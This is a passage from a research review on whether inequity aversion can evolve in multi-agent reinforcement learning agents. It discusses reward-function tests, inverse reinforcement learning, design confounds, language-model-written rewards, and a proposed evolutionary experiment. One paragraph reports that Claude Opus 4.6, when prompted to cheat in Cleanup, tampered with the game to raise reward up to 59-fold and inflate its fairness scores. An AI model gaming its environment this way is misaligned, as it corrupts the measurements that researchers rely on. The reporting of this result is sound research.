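| Raise the price of helping | Never helps | Helps up to a limit, ahead or behind | Never helps | Helps up to a limit, only when ahead |
| Infer the weight on the partner's reward | Zero | Positive | Negative | Positive when ahead, negative when behind |

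### Reading the reward function

When the reward function is a separate network, experimenters can extend the earlier extra-apple test to many payoffs. They could hold the agent's own payoff at 10, vary a co-player's from 0 to 20, and plot the intrinsic reward. For an inequity-averse agent, the curve rises with slope β until the co-player's payoff reaches 10, then falls with slope α. In a larger group, they would vary one co-player's payoff at a time, and the formula divides both slopes by the number of co-players.

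A single curve of reward against the co-player's payoff, with the agent's own payoff fixed, can wrongly suggest inequity aversion. Suppose a network gives an agent more reward as the pair's total payoff rises to 20, and less as it rises further. If the agent's own payoff is 10, the reward peaks when the co-player also has 10, just as it would under inequity aversion. But if the agent's payoff is 5, inequity aversion puts the peak at 5, while this network puts it at 15. Experimenters therefore need to measure the reward across a full grid of own and others' payoffs.

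They can then find the α and β that bring the Fehr-Schmidt formula closest to the network's output. The fit has to allow negative values, because otherwise an altruistic reward, which rises with the co-player's payoff whether the agent is ahead or behind, would probably look like guilt without envy. Fitting rival formulas, such as concern for the group's total payoff, also helps, because even the best values of α and β may describe the network badly.

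Fitted values can be difficult to interpret, as in *A Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Study of Evolution of Communication and Teaching* (Dizaji, 2024), which simulated an economy where six agents gathered materials, traded, built houses and paid taxes. Dizaji did not train the agents with inequity-averse rewards, but afterwards estimated α and β from the rewards they had received. The search covered only positive values, so it could not have identified an agent as spiteful or altruistic. The fitted values may also describe how earnings were distributed rather than what the agents valued.

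In one version of the economy, β fell as the agents came to use the same words for materials, but in another it rose. Dizaji ran only one simulation for each combination of settings and calls the results tentative.

Even an accurate fit can include payoffs that never occurred while the network was evolving. Selection does not act on the reward function's output for such payoffs, so that part of the grid may reflect only chance mutations. Giving more weight to payoffs that agents encountered would be better.

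### Training new agents with the evolved reward

The evolved reward function may seem to encode a preference for fairness but have little effect on behaviour. The evolved agents may also behave fairly because of habits they inherited with their policies. To test whether the reward function itself produces fair behaviour, experimenters could freeze it and use it to train new agents with randomly initialised policy networks. A control group would learn from the extrinsic reward alone.

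If the new agents' partners were scripted to always make the same choice, the agents couldn't gain by teaching or rewarding them. The experimenters could use the prisoner's dilemma and the cleaning game, both described earlier. In the cleaning game, a lone cleaner earns 1 and its partner earns 9.

Neither game alone is enough to tell the four types of agent apart. Selfish and spiteful agents both defect in the prisoner's dilemma. In the cleaning game, selfish and altruistic agents both clean when their partner eats and eat when their partner cleans. But each type has a different combination of behaviours across the two games.

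Weak preferences can still be hard to recognise. With a β below 0.75, an inequity-averse agent in the cleaning game would eat even when its partner cleans, just as a spiteful agent would. New games can also produce payoffs far outside the range in which the reward network evolved. If new agents fail to share, the experimenters should check whether the agents learned the game and whether the network's output still makes sense at those payoffs.

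### Choices that bring nothing back

A more direct test lets an agent help or harm a partner who cannot respond. In addition to Cleanup and Harvest, Hughes and colleagues built three small games of this kind, called Dictate apples, Take apples and Give apples. With no later rounds and no audience, a selfish agent gains nothing from sharing or destroying apples.

The agent needs to face the same choice when it is ahead and when it is behind in the payoffs that its reward function compares. Suppose it can give up 1 apple so that its partner gains 3. If the inequity-averse agent in the table is well ahead, it loses 1 apple but its lead shrinks by 4, so its reward rises by 0.8 × 4 − 1 = 2.2. If it is behind, its shortfall grows by 4 and its reward falls by 5. The altruistic agent's reward rises by 0.5 in both positions.

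Like fines, choices that harm the partner can separate envy from spite. If the agent can give up 1 unit of reward to reduce its partner's reward by 3, the inequity-averse agent gains 1 unit of utility when it is behind and loses 2.6 when it is ahead, while the spiteful agent gains 0.5 either way.

In these choices, giving should reduce the agent's own reward. If giving doesn't affect its reward, a selfish agent is indifferent and may give about half the time, which could look like weak altruism. An agent that learned to share in a game where sharing increased its reward may also keep sharing in the test out of habit. More training in the test game should remove the habit in selfish agents, while agents with a strong enough preference for fairness should keep giving.

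### Raising the price of helping

Making an agent give up more to help shows how strong its preference is. Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, tried this with a tall agent and a short agent collecting fruit. The tall agent could pick and eat any fruit. The short agent couldn't reach the trees, often failed to pick fruit from shrubs, and could eat only yellow fruit, which looked the same as red fruit to the tall agent. The short agent therefore had to show which fruit it wanted by trying to pick it. They counted an act of help when the short agent tried and failed to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent picked and dropped that fruit, and the short agent ate it.

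A strip of desert separated the red fruit from the yellow. The tall agent could eat nothing while crossing it, so helping took more time away from eating when the desert was wider. Training included deserts up to 15 cells wide, and the tests included deserts up to 20 cells wide. Each agent had a memory that let it adjust to a new width without further training.

Mao and colleagues compared three tall agents that had guilt but no envy. As the desert widened, the agent with β = 0.75 consistently helped more than the one with β = 0.5. The agent with β = 0.25 stopped helping as soon as the width increased.

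The Fehr-Schmidt formula predicts this order. An agent that is well ahead of one partner will help as long as it gives up no more than β/(1 − β) times what the partner gains. For the three values of β, that limit is three times the partner's gain, equal to the gain, and a third of it. The experiment measured the sacrifice in travel time and compared running totals, so these limits don't translate directly into desert widths.

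The results also show that a guilty agent can look selfish if even the easiest version of the test demands too much of it. An agent may also keep helping only because it adapts poorly when helping becomes more demanding, and so look guilty when it isn't. Mao and colleagues therefore propose a second test in which a morally neutral behaviour becomes more demanding. If an agent also kept crossing a wide desert for fruit that it alone would eat, its continued helping would be weaker evidence of guilt. They had not run this control, so they drew no conclusion about the agents' motives. They also doubted that their agents would behave differently if the short agent were absent.

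Testing how much reward an agent will give up to help its partner measures the strength of its preference better than the type. An altruistic agent that valued its partner's payoff as much as its own would have the same limit as an inequity-averse agent with β = 0.5, as long as both were ahead of their partners. The tall agent could eat more kinds of fruit and reach more of them, so it was probably ahead most of the time. To tell guilt from altruism, experimenters would have to repeat the test when the helper is behind. An inequity-averse agent should then stop helping, however little reward it had to give up.

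### Inferring the reward from behaviour

Some subjects have no reward function that researchers can inspect, such as animals or agents that inherit only behaviour. Researchers can then try inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for rewards that would explain what the subjects do. This is difficult because different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour.

Suppose an agent has a discount factor of 0.99. We give it an extra reward of 0.99 for arriving at the river, subtract 0.01 for each further step it stays, and subtract 1 when it leaves. No matter when it leaves, these changes add up to zero after discounting. The agent's best policy is therefore the same as before, even though it may seem to be rewarded for going to the river. This is an example of potential-based shaping. It may alter how fast an agent learns, but an observer cannot detect it from the final behaviour in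 that environment.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied this problem for agents that may care about one another. In their model, agent i learns from

Rᵢ = rᵢ + λᵢ/(n − 1) · Σ rₖ

where rᵢ is the agent's personal reward, the sum covers the personal rewards of the other n − 1 agents, and λᵢ is its altruism. A positive λ means that the agent values others' rewards, zero means that it is selfish, and a negative value means that it gains from their losses. If a cook keeps passing ingredients to a colleague, for instance, it may want the colleague to succeed or may simply enjoy passing ingredients.

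Villin and Dimitrakakis proved that watching the same agents in different groups can resolve this ambiguity. If each agent appears in two groups whose members behave differently enough, an observer can identify its altruism exactly and its personal rewards up to a constant. The proof assumes that the observer knows each agent's policy, that the policies are in equilibrium and that the agents know one another's personal rewards.

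Their inference methods also worked with limited data. In randomly generated three-player games, the best method had an altruism error of 0.024 with data from several groups and 0.352 with data from only one. Random guessing would give an error of 1. In a simulated kitchen with three slightly antisocial chefs who worked in pairs, using data from all three pairs reduced the error from 0.076 to 0.008.

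The researchers then used the inferred rewards to train artificial partners with different levels of altruism. Partners meant to be more altruistic helped the chefs more when the rewards came from the best method. But when the rewards came from an existing method that had data from only one pair, raising the intended altruism did not help the chefs and sometimes made them worse off.

Experimenters who study Cleanup and Harvest already know the extrinsic reward for apples and fines, so they would only have to infer how agents value what others earn. However, the model of Villin and Dimitrakakis gives each agent a single λ, whether it is ahead or behind, so it cannot represent inequity aversion.

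With one co-player, an agent with α = 0.5 and β = 0.25 values the other's payoff at a third of its own when ahead and at minus a third when behind. If an observer sees the agent equally often in both positions, a single weight λ could come out near zero, and the agent would look selfish. To detect inequity aversion, the model would need a separate weight for each position and enough observations of both.

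## What would count as emergence rather than design

Even if tests like these show that an evolved reward function penalises both having more than others and having less, the experimenters may have built that preference in. They have to choose the agents, the game and the rule for copying, so design is a matter of degree. An inequity-averse population is weak evidence of emergence if the search could hardly have ended anywhere else, and much stronger evidence if it could have reached selfishness, altruism or spite just as easily.

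### Where design enters

Even before selection begins, the form of the reward function determines how likely agents are to be inequity-averse. If agents inherit only α and β, and neither can be negative, every mutant is either selfish or inequity-averse to some degree. A β that mutates freely between 0 and 1 will average 0.5 without any selection. If both parameters can take either sign, one random draw in four makes both positive.

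Finding inequity aversion would be far more surprising in the network that Wang and colleagues evolved than in the formula, because it requires a particular pattern of signs across the network's 12 weights. Random signs have only a 1 in 2,048 chance of producing that pattern.

A designer can also build part of inequity aversion into an agent's inputs. If the agent receives its lead over the others as a number, a single negative weight on that number is enough to produce guilt. If it receives everyone's rewards, the subtraction that computes the lead also has to evolve, and if it receives raw pixels, even more does. Mohamed and colleagues withheld others' rewards from their agents but kept the Fehr-Schmidt formula, which reduced the design in the inputs but left the form of the aversion fully designed.

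Starting values matter because a preference present from the start only has to survive. *Inequity aversion and the evolution of cooperation* (2014) let an inequity-aversion parameter λ evolve for 15,000 generations, but drew its starting values from between 0 and 5. A positive λ at the end would show only that selection hadn't removed it. A population that starts at zero or spiteful is a harder test. The initial mix can also decide the outcome. In their second 2013 paper, Hetzer and Sornette found that populations ended up defecting or coordinating, depending on which preferences predominated.

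A fitness measure can favour equality without mentioning fairness. Mohamed and colleagues considered the objection that their learners looked fair only because of how the researchers had selected them. They compared settings chosen by total return with settings chosen by Nash welfare, which multiplies the players' returns together, so one very poor player lowers the score sharply. In Escape Room with seven agents, selecting by Nash welfare favoured a setting that reached 72 per cent of the optimum over one that produced more but left the poorest agent at a loss. In Commons Harvest, it favoured settings that made agents equal by cutting production to the level of selfish learners. If evolution used such a score as fitness, it would be unsurprising if inequity-averse rewards evolved. Their evolution would be most informative if selection depended only on each agent's own return.

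Matching rules can favour a preference in the same way. In Harvest, Wang and colleagues' cooperativeness score was higher for agents that earned less than average, so the scoring rule itself would give restrained partners to an agent that avoided being ahead. Guilt that evolved under this rule would be weaker evidence of emergence. The cleaning score in Cleanup has no direct link to equality. Matching agents at random, or letting them choose their own partners, would reduce the designer's influence.

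The game may also make fairness easy to find. In Torsell's bargaining game, asking for half is one of only three possible demands, and players who dislike unequal splits settle on it quickly. Güth and Napel admit that nobody knows how to model the "game of life" that shapes preferences, and show that which preferences are stable depends on the mix of games. A result would therefore be stronger evidence of emergence if it held across several games chosen in advance, including some like the cleaning game, where inequity-averse pairs earn less than selfish ones.

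Finally, a preference can win because its rivals are few or weak. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* argues that indirect evolutionary models artificially restrict the strategies that agents can use. Hetzer and Sornette had seven rules compete, more than most such models do, but they handicapped the selfish one. Under the other six rules, an agent changed its behaviour whenever it earned less than it needed to survive. A selfish agent changed only when its earnings fell, so one with steady but inadequate earnings would keep behaving the same way until it died.

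### Does evolving only α and β count?

Hughes and colleagues found their best weights, α and β, by trying many values. If evolution chose the values instead, a critic could call it an automated version of the same search. Wang and colleagues come close to this view when they describe reward weights as just another set of hyperparameters, the settings that engineers tune. Economists had already supplied the comparison between payoffs, so such an experiment could not show that evolution invented it.

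The signs and sizes of the envy and guilt weights could still be surprising. Selection could drive both to zero, make the guilt weight β negative, or make guilt stronger than envy, as Mohamed and colleagues' tuning did in two games. They scored whole groups, however, whereas selection on each agent's own return would show which values spread among competitors. If β rose from zero under those conditions, that would be a finding about guilt. But only the strength of inequity aversion would have evolved, because people had written its form.

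### Does selecting on group return build in the answer?

It is harder to call cooperation emergent in the case of the shared reward networks. Selection copied them according to their group's total return, so a critic can say that the experiment made cooperation the goal. Cooperation is hard to explain because selfish individuals can profit from others' restraint, and sharing kept selfish networks from doing so.

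Wang and colleagues point to similar arrangements in nature. Free-living slime mould cells sometimes join to form a stalk that produces spores. Many bacteria take up plasmids, pieces of DNA from their surroundings or other individuals, and can cooperate in social dilemmas as a result. In humans, a reward network could stand for a shared cultural norm, whose spread depends on the success of the groups that follow it. The researchers concede that their model isn't a typical case of multi-level selection, because policies keep moving from one reward network to another.

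These examples show that group-level fitness isn't artificial in itself, but the comparison with norms covers only part of the design. People can break a norm while their neighbours keep it, and others may copy those who break it. The players in the experiment couldn't do this because they had no private reward function to use instead. The experiment therefore shows what can evolve once a norm binds everyone in a group, but not how the norm came to bind them.

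The objection is much stronger against cooperation than against fairness, because selection on group totals builds in cooperation but does not directly favor equality. If the shared networks had clearly evolved penalties for being ahead and behind, that would have been informative, because simply valuing the group's total could have solved the problem. In Cleanup, the evolved weights suggest something close to that simpler solution.

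### When a language model writes the reward

Ordinary mutation raises β as often as it lowers it, so a steady rise across many populations points to selection. A language model's proposals aren't neutral in this way, because its training text contains much human writing about fairness and may include the published studies of Cleanup. Its first draft could therefore include a penalty for being ahead, before any selection has occurred.

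*The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) describes Eureka, a system that gave GPT-4 a simulator's source code and a description of the task, without examples. GPT-4 wrote reward functions and revised them after training, and they outperformed human experts' rewards on 83 per cent of 29 robotics tasks. A model could similarly tell from Cleanup's source code that some agents can eat while others work.

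*LERO* (Wei, Shan and Li, 2025) used a language model to mutate and combine rewards for groups of agents. Every reward followed a template that added an individual component to a team component, so concern for the team was there from the start. In one navigation task, rewards that the model wrote without any evolution improved one algorithm's performance by 33.3 per cent, a gain that selection cannot explain. Another algorithm did worse with those rewards.

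Both the starting reward and the feedback can steer the proposals. In *EvoNav*, Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026) criticise hand-written rewards for biases that are hard to detect, but their own search starts from a seed reward and relies on the "broad world knowledge" of a language model, whose biases may be no easier to detect. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) also gives the model feedback on how work was distributed among agents. If the feedback shows that one agent did most of the work, the model may add a term to distribute it more evenly, whether or not that term raises fitness.

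The search closest to the question is in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, where Gallego (2026) had language models write policies for Cleanup instead of rewards. Ten agents all ran the same program. Gallego instructed the models to maximise reward per agent. In one condition, the models also saw measures of how the group was doing, including equality, which the prompt defined as "fairness of reward distribution".

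| Model and feedback in Cleanup | Group reward per step | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reward only | 1.79 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reward and social measures | 2.75 | 0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reward only | 1.14 | −0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reward and social measures | 1.37 | 0.09 |

Gallego argues that the extra measures helped the models distinguish too much cleaning from too little, since both lower the average reward. That is plausible, but the same feedback also showed the models what counts as fair. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it had three runs per condition and showed all the measures together. Tampering can also produce a false equality score. When Gallego prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to cheat, the model found ways to tamper with the game that raised reward up to 59-fold and improved the social measures too.

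*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) builds on this approach by letting a coding agent also rewrite the prompts, feedback and helper functions. Different welfare objectives led to different kinds of cooperation, so a fair result might simply reflect the chosen objective.

Such searches could still provide evidence if experimenters measured the model's bias. They could run the same search with randomly chosen parents and shuffled scores, then count how many reward programs penalise an agent for being ahead. The scores need shuffling because a model that sees the real ones can favour high-scoring programs even when the parents are chosen at random. If 40 per cent of programs contain the penalty in this control and 45 per cent in the real search, selection has added little. Neutral variable names would help, but a model might still recognise a public goods game from its code.

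### Origin, survival and the criteria

A preference may appear, spread while rare, and persist once common, and each of these needs separate evidence. Torsell's result is about spreading and persistence, because the model starts with some inequity-averse players. Torsell also notes that we can learn little from the result about populations with other preferences, and that inequity aversion may be harmful in other games.

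Torsell's appendix provides a partial check on whether the preference could evolve from a strength of zero. It lists earnings for players with strengths of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. In a population at any of the first four strengths, a rare mutant one step higher earns more than the residents, by 8, 5, 3 and 2 units respectively. Mutation in steps of 0.25 could therefore take the population from selfishness to a strength of 1. The appendix doesn't cover smaller steps or negative strengths, which would make players enjoy unequal splits.

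A claim that inequity aversion emerged should meet four criteria, once tests have shown that the preference is inequity aversion at all:

1. Mutation could reach the preference, but the population started without it and mutation alone did not favour it.
2. It arose in most of several populations that evolved separately. If α and β can take either sign, chance makes both positive in one population in four, but in five out of five only about once in 1,000 tries.
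3. It beat rivals that the experimenters named in advance, including selfishness, altruism, concern for the group's total and spite, and those rivals could learn equally well.
4. It disappears when the experimenters remove its supposed cause. If new populations no longer acquire the preference, the cause was needed for its origin. If populations that already have it lose it, the cause was needed for its survival.

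The table applies these criteria to the studies that come closest and to some designed cases for contrast.

| Study | Absent at first but reachable | Separate runs | Rivals beaten | Effect of removing the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues, hand-written guilt and envy | No, written in | No evolution | No competition to be copied | Delaying the penalty removed its benefits, but the preference was fixed |
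| Zhang and colleagues, added reward for equal payoffs | No, weight set by hand | No evolution | None | At a weight of zero, most offers were still fair |
| *Inequity aversion and the evolution of cooperation* | No, λ started between 0 and 5 | 20, reported as averages | Other values of λ | Tested for cooperation, not for the preference |
| Kim and Lee, bargaining | No, both types present | Varied starting mixes | Selfishness | Hiding types mostly removed the advantage |
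| Torsell, bargaining with learning | No, both types present | 1,000, with 990 takeovers | Selfishness | Almost no advantage when the unequal demands were 4 and 6 |
| McAvoy and colleagues, learning rule for equality and joint payoff | No, rule supplied | Selection calculated from average payoffs | Selfish learning | Selfish learning won when partners had little time to learn |
| Hetzer and Sornette, dislike of being underpaid | Yes, but as a ready-made rule | 128 for each pair of rules | Six rules, one at a time | Not tested for the preference |
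| Wang and colleagues, shared reward networks | Roughly reachable, starting weights not reported | No separate populations reported | Inequity aversion did not clearly win | Separate networks with random matching cooperated little, but their weights are unknown |

None of these studies meets all four criteria. Hetzer and Sornette come closest. The takeovers in their simulations are informative because mutation favored neither of the two competing rules, so without selection each would have been equally common on average. But a single mutation could turn an agent with any other rule into one that compared both earnings and contributions. Their model therefore shows that the complete rule can spread once it appears, but not that evolution could build the comparison from simpler parts.

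## Experiments that would answer the question

Researchers now have the methods and software to run an experiment that could meet all four criteria for emergence. The design proposed here combines parts of published studies, and its predictions come from the models discussed earlier.

### What the agents would inherit and learn

Each agent inherits one small function, g, of two numbers: its own running total of rewards, eᵢ, and a co-player's, eⱼ. The program applies g to each co-player in turn and averages the results over the N − 1 co-players to get the agent's intrinsic reward:

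uᵢ = 1/(N − 1) · Σ g(eᵢ, eⱼ)

Four hinge units are enough for g:

g(eᵢ, eⱼ) = Σ vₖ · max(aₖeᵢ + bₖeⱼ, 0), with k from 1 to 4

This takes 12 inherited numbers for a group of any size. The network that Wang and colleagues evolved had separate weights for each co-player and too few units to express the Fehr-Schmidt formula. In this design, two units express it exactly. One measures the co-player's lead (a = −1, b = 1, v = −α) and the other the agent's own lead (a = 1, b = −1, v = −β). Two units can also express altruism or spite, so the form of the function allows any of these preferences, and the subtraction that inequity aversion needs still has to evolve.

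The weights a and b start at random values, with either sign equally likely, while the output weights v start at zero. Every agent is therefore selfish at first, but a single mutation in an output weight can make a co-player's gain raise or lower the agent's own reward. If all the weights started at zero, no single mutation would have any effect, because the function multiplies the output weights by the other weights.

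Mutations need to cover a wide range of sizes, because the best values Hughes and colleagues found were 0.05 for guilt and 5 for envy. In their simulation of food rewards, Kanagawa and Doya drew mutations from a Cauchy distribution, which gives mostly small changes and a few large jumps. With their scale of 0.02, half of all mutations are smaller than 0.02, and about one in 80 is larger than 1. If each weight mutates in one generation out of ten, a weight that doesn't affect selection will typically move by about 0.6 over 300 generations.

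Every generation begins with untrained policies, so offspring inherit a reward function but no learned behavior. Each policy's inputs include every agent's running total but exclude the agent's own intrinsic reward, which agents could otherwise use as a signal to coordinate. An agent's fitness is its own lifetime extrinsic return, including fines. Its expected number of offspring rises in proportion to how far that return exceeds the population average.

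In the baseline condition, 50 agents play Cleanup with new, randomly chosen co-players in every episode, and no agent sees another's reward function. The game should be changed so that each episode starts with a partly clean river, which would let even selfish agents earn something. Without this change, selfish groups earn almost nothing, so fitness would hardly differ between agents, and the reward functions would drift until some group happened to clean.

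### Changing one condition at a time

The table lists the baseline and seven variations. Each variation changes one thing from the baseline, except the short-life variation, which changes one thing from the condition with lifelong co-players.

| Condition | What changes | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | No preference beyond what drift produces |
| Similar co-players | About half of an agent's co-players have reward functions close to its own | Concern for the group's total |
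| Lifelong co-players | The same five agents play together for life | Inequity aversion is possible, but less likely than in pairs |
| Short life | Lifelong co-players have a tenth of the time to learn | No preference beyond drift |
| Visible reward functions | Each policy sees how its co-players' rewards respond to the earnings of others | Inequity aversion is possible, but less likely than in pairs |
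| Group fitness | An agent's fitness is its whole group's return | Concern for the group's total |
| Small population | There are 10 agents instead of 50 | Spite |
| Harvest | The agents play Harvest instead of Cleanup | Envy, if deterring greedy neighbours brings in more than the fines take away |

Lifelong co-players and visible reward functions should help inequity aversion less in groups of five than in pairs, because in a group of five an agent can single out one co-player only by fining it, not by refusing to clean. Lifespan should matter mainly when co-players stay together. In a population of 10, fining a rival noticeably raises an agent's standing relative to the others, so selection should favour harming rivals.

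When similar agents meet, concern for the total should spread more easily than inequity aversion, because inequity-averse agents hold back while they are rare. Results from groups with built-in preferences provide some evidence for the same prediction under group fitness. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained agents that valued each co-player's reward at a fixed fraction of their own. The table gives the mean returns in their versions of Cleanup and Harvest.

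| Value of a co-player's reward relative to one's own | Clean Up | Harvest: Open |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 67 |
| 0.25 | 1,260 | 70 |
| 0.5 | 1,780 | 283 |
| 0.75 | 1,310 | 393 |
| 1 | 970 | 420 |

In Clean Up, groups did best when agents valued others' rewards at about half their own, although returns varied a lot between runs. Guo and colleagues suggest that keeping some individual incentive makes it easier for an agent to learn which of its actions helped. If running totals keep 97.5 per cent of their value at each step and the discount factor is 0.99, valuing others' rewards at half one's own corresponds to a g that rises by about 0.07 for each unit in a co-player's total, which a few ordinary mutations could produce. In Harvest, valuing others' rewards at 0.25 of one's own hardly improved on selfishness, so agents would have to evolve a higher weight before the group gained much.

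Agents that aimed for equal shares did much worse. They earned 51 in Clean Up, where altruistic agents earned 1,411, and 68 in Harvest, where selfish agents earned 80 in the same comparison. As with McKee and colleagues' agents, this may partly be because the researchers tuned the strength of the preference on altruistic agents. Still, selection on group returns would probably not favour equality for its own sake.

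### Controls

The most important control assigns fitness at random. Reward functions leave the same numbers of offspring as in the real experiment, but chance decides which function leaves how many. Because earnings don't affect reproduction in this control, the agents don't have to play or learn, and experimenters could simulate thousands of these populations with very little computation. They should run separate simulations for each population size and strength of selection.

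Another control gives the reward function co-players' running totals from a different episode, so the numbers look realistic but are unrelated to the players present. This guards against a problem that Kanagawa and Doya encountered in their simulation of prey and predators. To find out whether fear depended on being hunted, they replaced the predators with stationary pits that drained 10 units of an agent's energy. In all five populations they analysed, agents evolved a positive reward for seeing pits. They suspect this happened because food collected around the pits. Similarly, agents might come to value a co-player's earnings because they indicate that apples are growing. Agents might also use the running totals to tell how far an episode has progressed, since totals tend to start low. Only a use like the second could still work with totals from another episode.

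The third control removes the dilemma. The river cleans itself and nobody can fine anyone, but the agents still share a field of apples. If guilt or concern for the total evolves just as often in this control, it evolved for some reason other than helping to solve the dilemma. It might help newborn agents explore, as the reward for movement may have done in the earlier simulation of food rewards.

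If no preference evolves, the experimenters could give half of a new population inequity aversion at the start. If it dies out, selection works against it under those conditions. If it persists, it's more likely that mutation failed to produce it in the first run, and a longer run or larger mutations might help.

### Counting populations, not agents

Each evolutionary run provides only one result, because agents in the same population are not independent tests. For their simulation of food rewards, Kanagawa and Doya plotted the last 5,000 agents from each of five runs. Those 25,000 agents provide only five results, and the sign of the reward for movement differed among them. Even if the sign had been the same in all five runs, chance alone would produce that one time in 16.

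To classify a run, experimenters would measure how g changes when a co-player gains, using payoffs that the agents had encountered. They would then assign the run the type that most of its agents belong to. They could confirm the result by placing new agents, trained with the evolved function, in the button games that Hughes and colleagues built. In those games, guilty agents gave away their own apples, and envious agents took apples from a richer player without gaining any themselves.

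The experimenters need to decide in advance when to classify a run. In one of the runs with predators that Kanagawa and Doya analysed, the lineage that lived in groups was larger until the more solitary lineage overtook it between 8 and 9 million steps, so the result would have depended on when the simulation stopped. They also excluded runs in which a population died out, and in the setting with the most food they used only five of 13 runs. If a preference makes extinction more likely, excluding those runs makes the preference look more successful than it is. The proposed experiment keeps the population size constant, so no runs have to be excluded for extinction.

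Suppose drift alone gives g the two signs of inequity aversion in one run out of four. The probability of seeing them in 10 or more of 20 runs is then about 0.014, so that result would be good evidence of selection. The probability of nine or more is 0.041, which just meets the usual 5 per cent threshold. If selection produced inequity aversion in half of all runs, an experiment with 20 runs would reach nine about three times in four. Testing ten conditions at once requires a stricter threshold, which 11 of 20 runs would meet.

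The figure of one in four is too high because it assumes that the two signs are independent. They tend to agree, because a hinge unit that is active both when the co-player is behind and when it is ahead affects the reward in the same way in both cases. Altruism and spite are therefore more common under drift than inequity aversion. For a network of many such units with normally distributed weights, inequity aversion would appear in only about one run in ten when the agent has 10 and the co-player has either 5 or 15. Finding it in six of 20 runs would then be as convincing as finding it in 10 of 20 at a rate of one in four.

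The proposed function has only four units and occasional large mutations, so its drift rate could also be different. If it were 40 per cent, drift alone would produce 10 or more inequity-averse runs out of 20 about a quarter of the time. Drift runs, in which fitness is random, would measure the rate, but far more than 20 are needed. If 5 of 20 drift runs and 10 of 20 selected runs showed inequity aversion, a difference at least that large in the same direction would still arise by chance about one time in ten.

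Another test, which does not require the drift rate, is to compare how often runs evolve inequity aversion and how often they evolve its opposite, a taste for inequality, in which the reward falls when a poorer co-player gains and rises when a richer one does. Reversing the signs of the output weights turns one preference into the other. Mutation favours neither sign, so drift produces the two equally often. If 10 runs ended with inequity aversion and only one with a taste for inequality, drift alone would produce a split at least that lopsided in that direction only about 0.6 per cent of the time.

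### Simulators and computing time

The proposed experiment requires an enormous number of steps, but simulators have become much faster. Melting Pot, a widely used collection of social games for learning agents, runs on ordinary processors. SocialJax runs nine such games on graphics processors, including Coins, Clean Up and three versions of Harvest. According to Guo and colleagues, agents can train for a billion steps of Coins in under three hours on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor. The same training in Melting Pot takes about 150 or 1,300 hours, depending on the learning software. Another library, JaxMARL, offers fast versions of two social-dilemma games.

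SocialJax would need some changes for this experiment. In its version of Clean Up, apples grow only if at least three cooperators clean the river, so the first agent with a tendency to clean would gain nothing from cleaning. The experimenters would have to slow the build-up of waste or lower that threshold. They would also have to check that both games include the fines that Hughes and colleagues used.

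The number of environment steps in one run is

population × lifetime × generations / players per game

because every step of a game gives each of its players one step of experience. The table gives estimates for a full-size run and two smaller versions. The lifetime of 5 million steps in Cleanup is the length of training that Mohamed and colleagues used. The other lifetimes are guesses, which pilot runs would have to check.

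| Version | Players | Population | Lifetime in steps | Generations | Environment steps per run | Time on one A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix game | 2 | 50 | 100,000 | 300 | 750 million | Minutes |
| Coins | 2 | 50 | 1 million | 300 | 7.5 billion | 1 to 5 days |
| Cleanup | 5 | 50 | 5 million | 300 | 15 billion | 10 to 24 days |

The lower estimates for Coins and Clean Up come from SocialJax. A billion training steps in three hours on Coins is about 93,000 steps per second. When agents act at random, Coins runs at 3.4 million steps per second and Clean Up at 610,000. If the ratio between the two games is the same during training, Clean Up would train at about 17,000 steps per second.

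This may be too optimistic, because the faster training method in SocialJax gives all players one shared network, while the proposed agents need separate ones. The higher estimates are therefore based on Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, in which each agent had its own network. It ran 10 million steps in 10 to 12 hours on an A100. With about 140 agents alive at a time, that is roughly 36,000 agent steps per second.

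With 20 runs for each of the eight conditions and the two controls that require learning, the full experiment would take about 42,000 to 96,000 hours on one A100, or roughly two and a half to six weeks on a hundred A100s. A single Cleanup run would take more than a year at Melting Pot's speed.

Matrix games should come first, because they need little enough computation for hundreds of runs and theory gives precise predictions for them. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma with hidden types, selfish newcomers should stop spreading once players meet their own type more than a third of the time. In Torsell's bargaining game, inequity aversion should spread when partners stay together for life. In the cleaning game, it should lose to selfishness if pairs cannot take turns. If the evolving agents fail to reproduce these results, the learning or the mutations are probably faulty, and it would be wasteful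 to go on to Cleanup.

Coins is a sensible next step. Each of two players has a colour, and a player who takes a coin of the other's colour reduces the other's reward. In SocialJax, pairs earned 39 when selfish, 93 when they valued each other's reward at a quarter of their own, and 162 at a half. Even weak concern for the other player helps a pair, so the evolution of such concern should be easier to detect. However, selfish and spiteful players both take every coin they can, so selection can hardly favour one over the other. The experimenters could then move to Cleanup, running the baseline and the conditions in which some preference had evolved in the smaller games.

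A later experiment could use a newer simulator to test whether an evolved preference still works in unfamiliar surroundings. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) extended Clean Up and Harvest with varying maps and hidden rules, such as which pairs of tools remove which kinds of waste. They tested language models rather than evolving agents, and they describe training learning agents in these games as an open challenge.

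Their results illustrate how selection can work against cooperators. When five different models played the cleaning game together, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning and earned far less than it had in a team of its own kind, while the models that cleaned least gained the most. If models had been copied according to their earnings, the free-riders would have spread. In the harvest game, Claude soon stopped leaving apples to regrow, because the others ate them.

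### What each outcome would show

In the table, a preference counts as an outcome only if it occurs more often than under drift and does not occur equally often in the other controls. "Nothing" means no preference meets this standard.

| Outcome | Reward when a poorer co-player gains | Reward when a richer co-player gains | What it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion | Rises | Falls | Selection can produce the whole preference, including the comparison between payoffs. The conditions in which it evolves would point to the cause. |
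| Guilt only | Rises | Stays the same | Agents can evolve to give things up when they are ahead. In the baseline, this would contradict the standard prediction for randomly matched strangers. |
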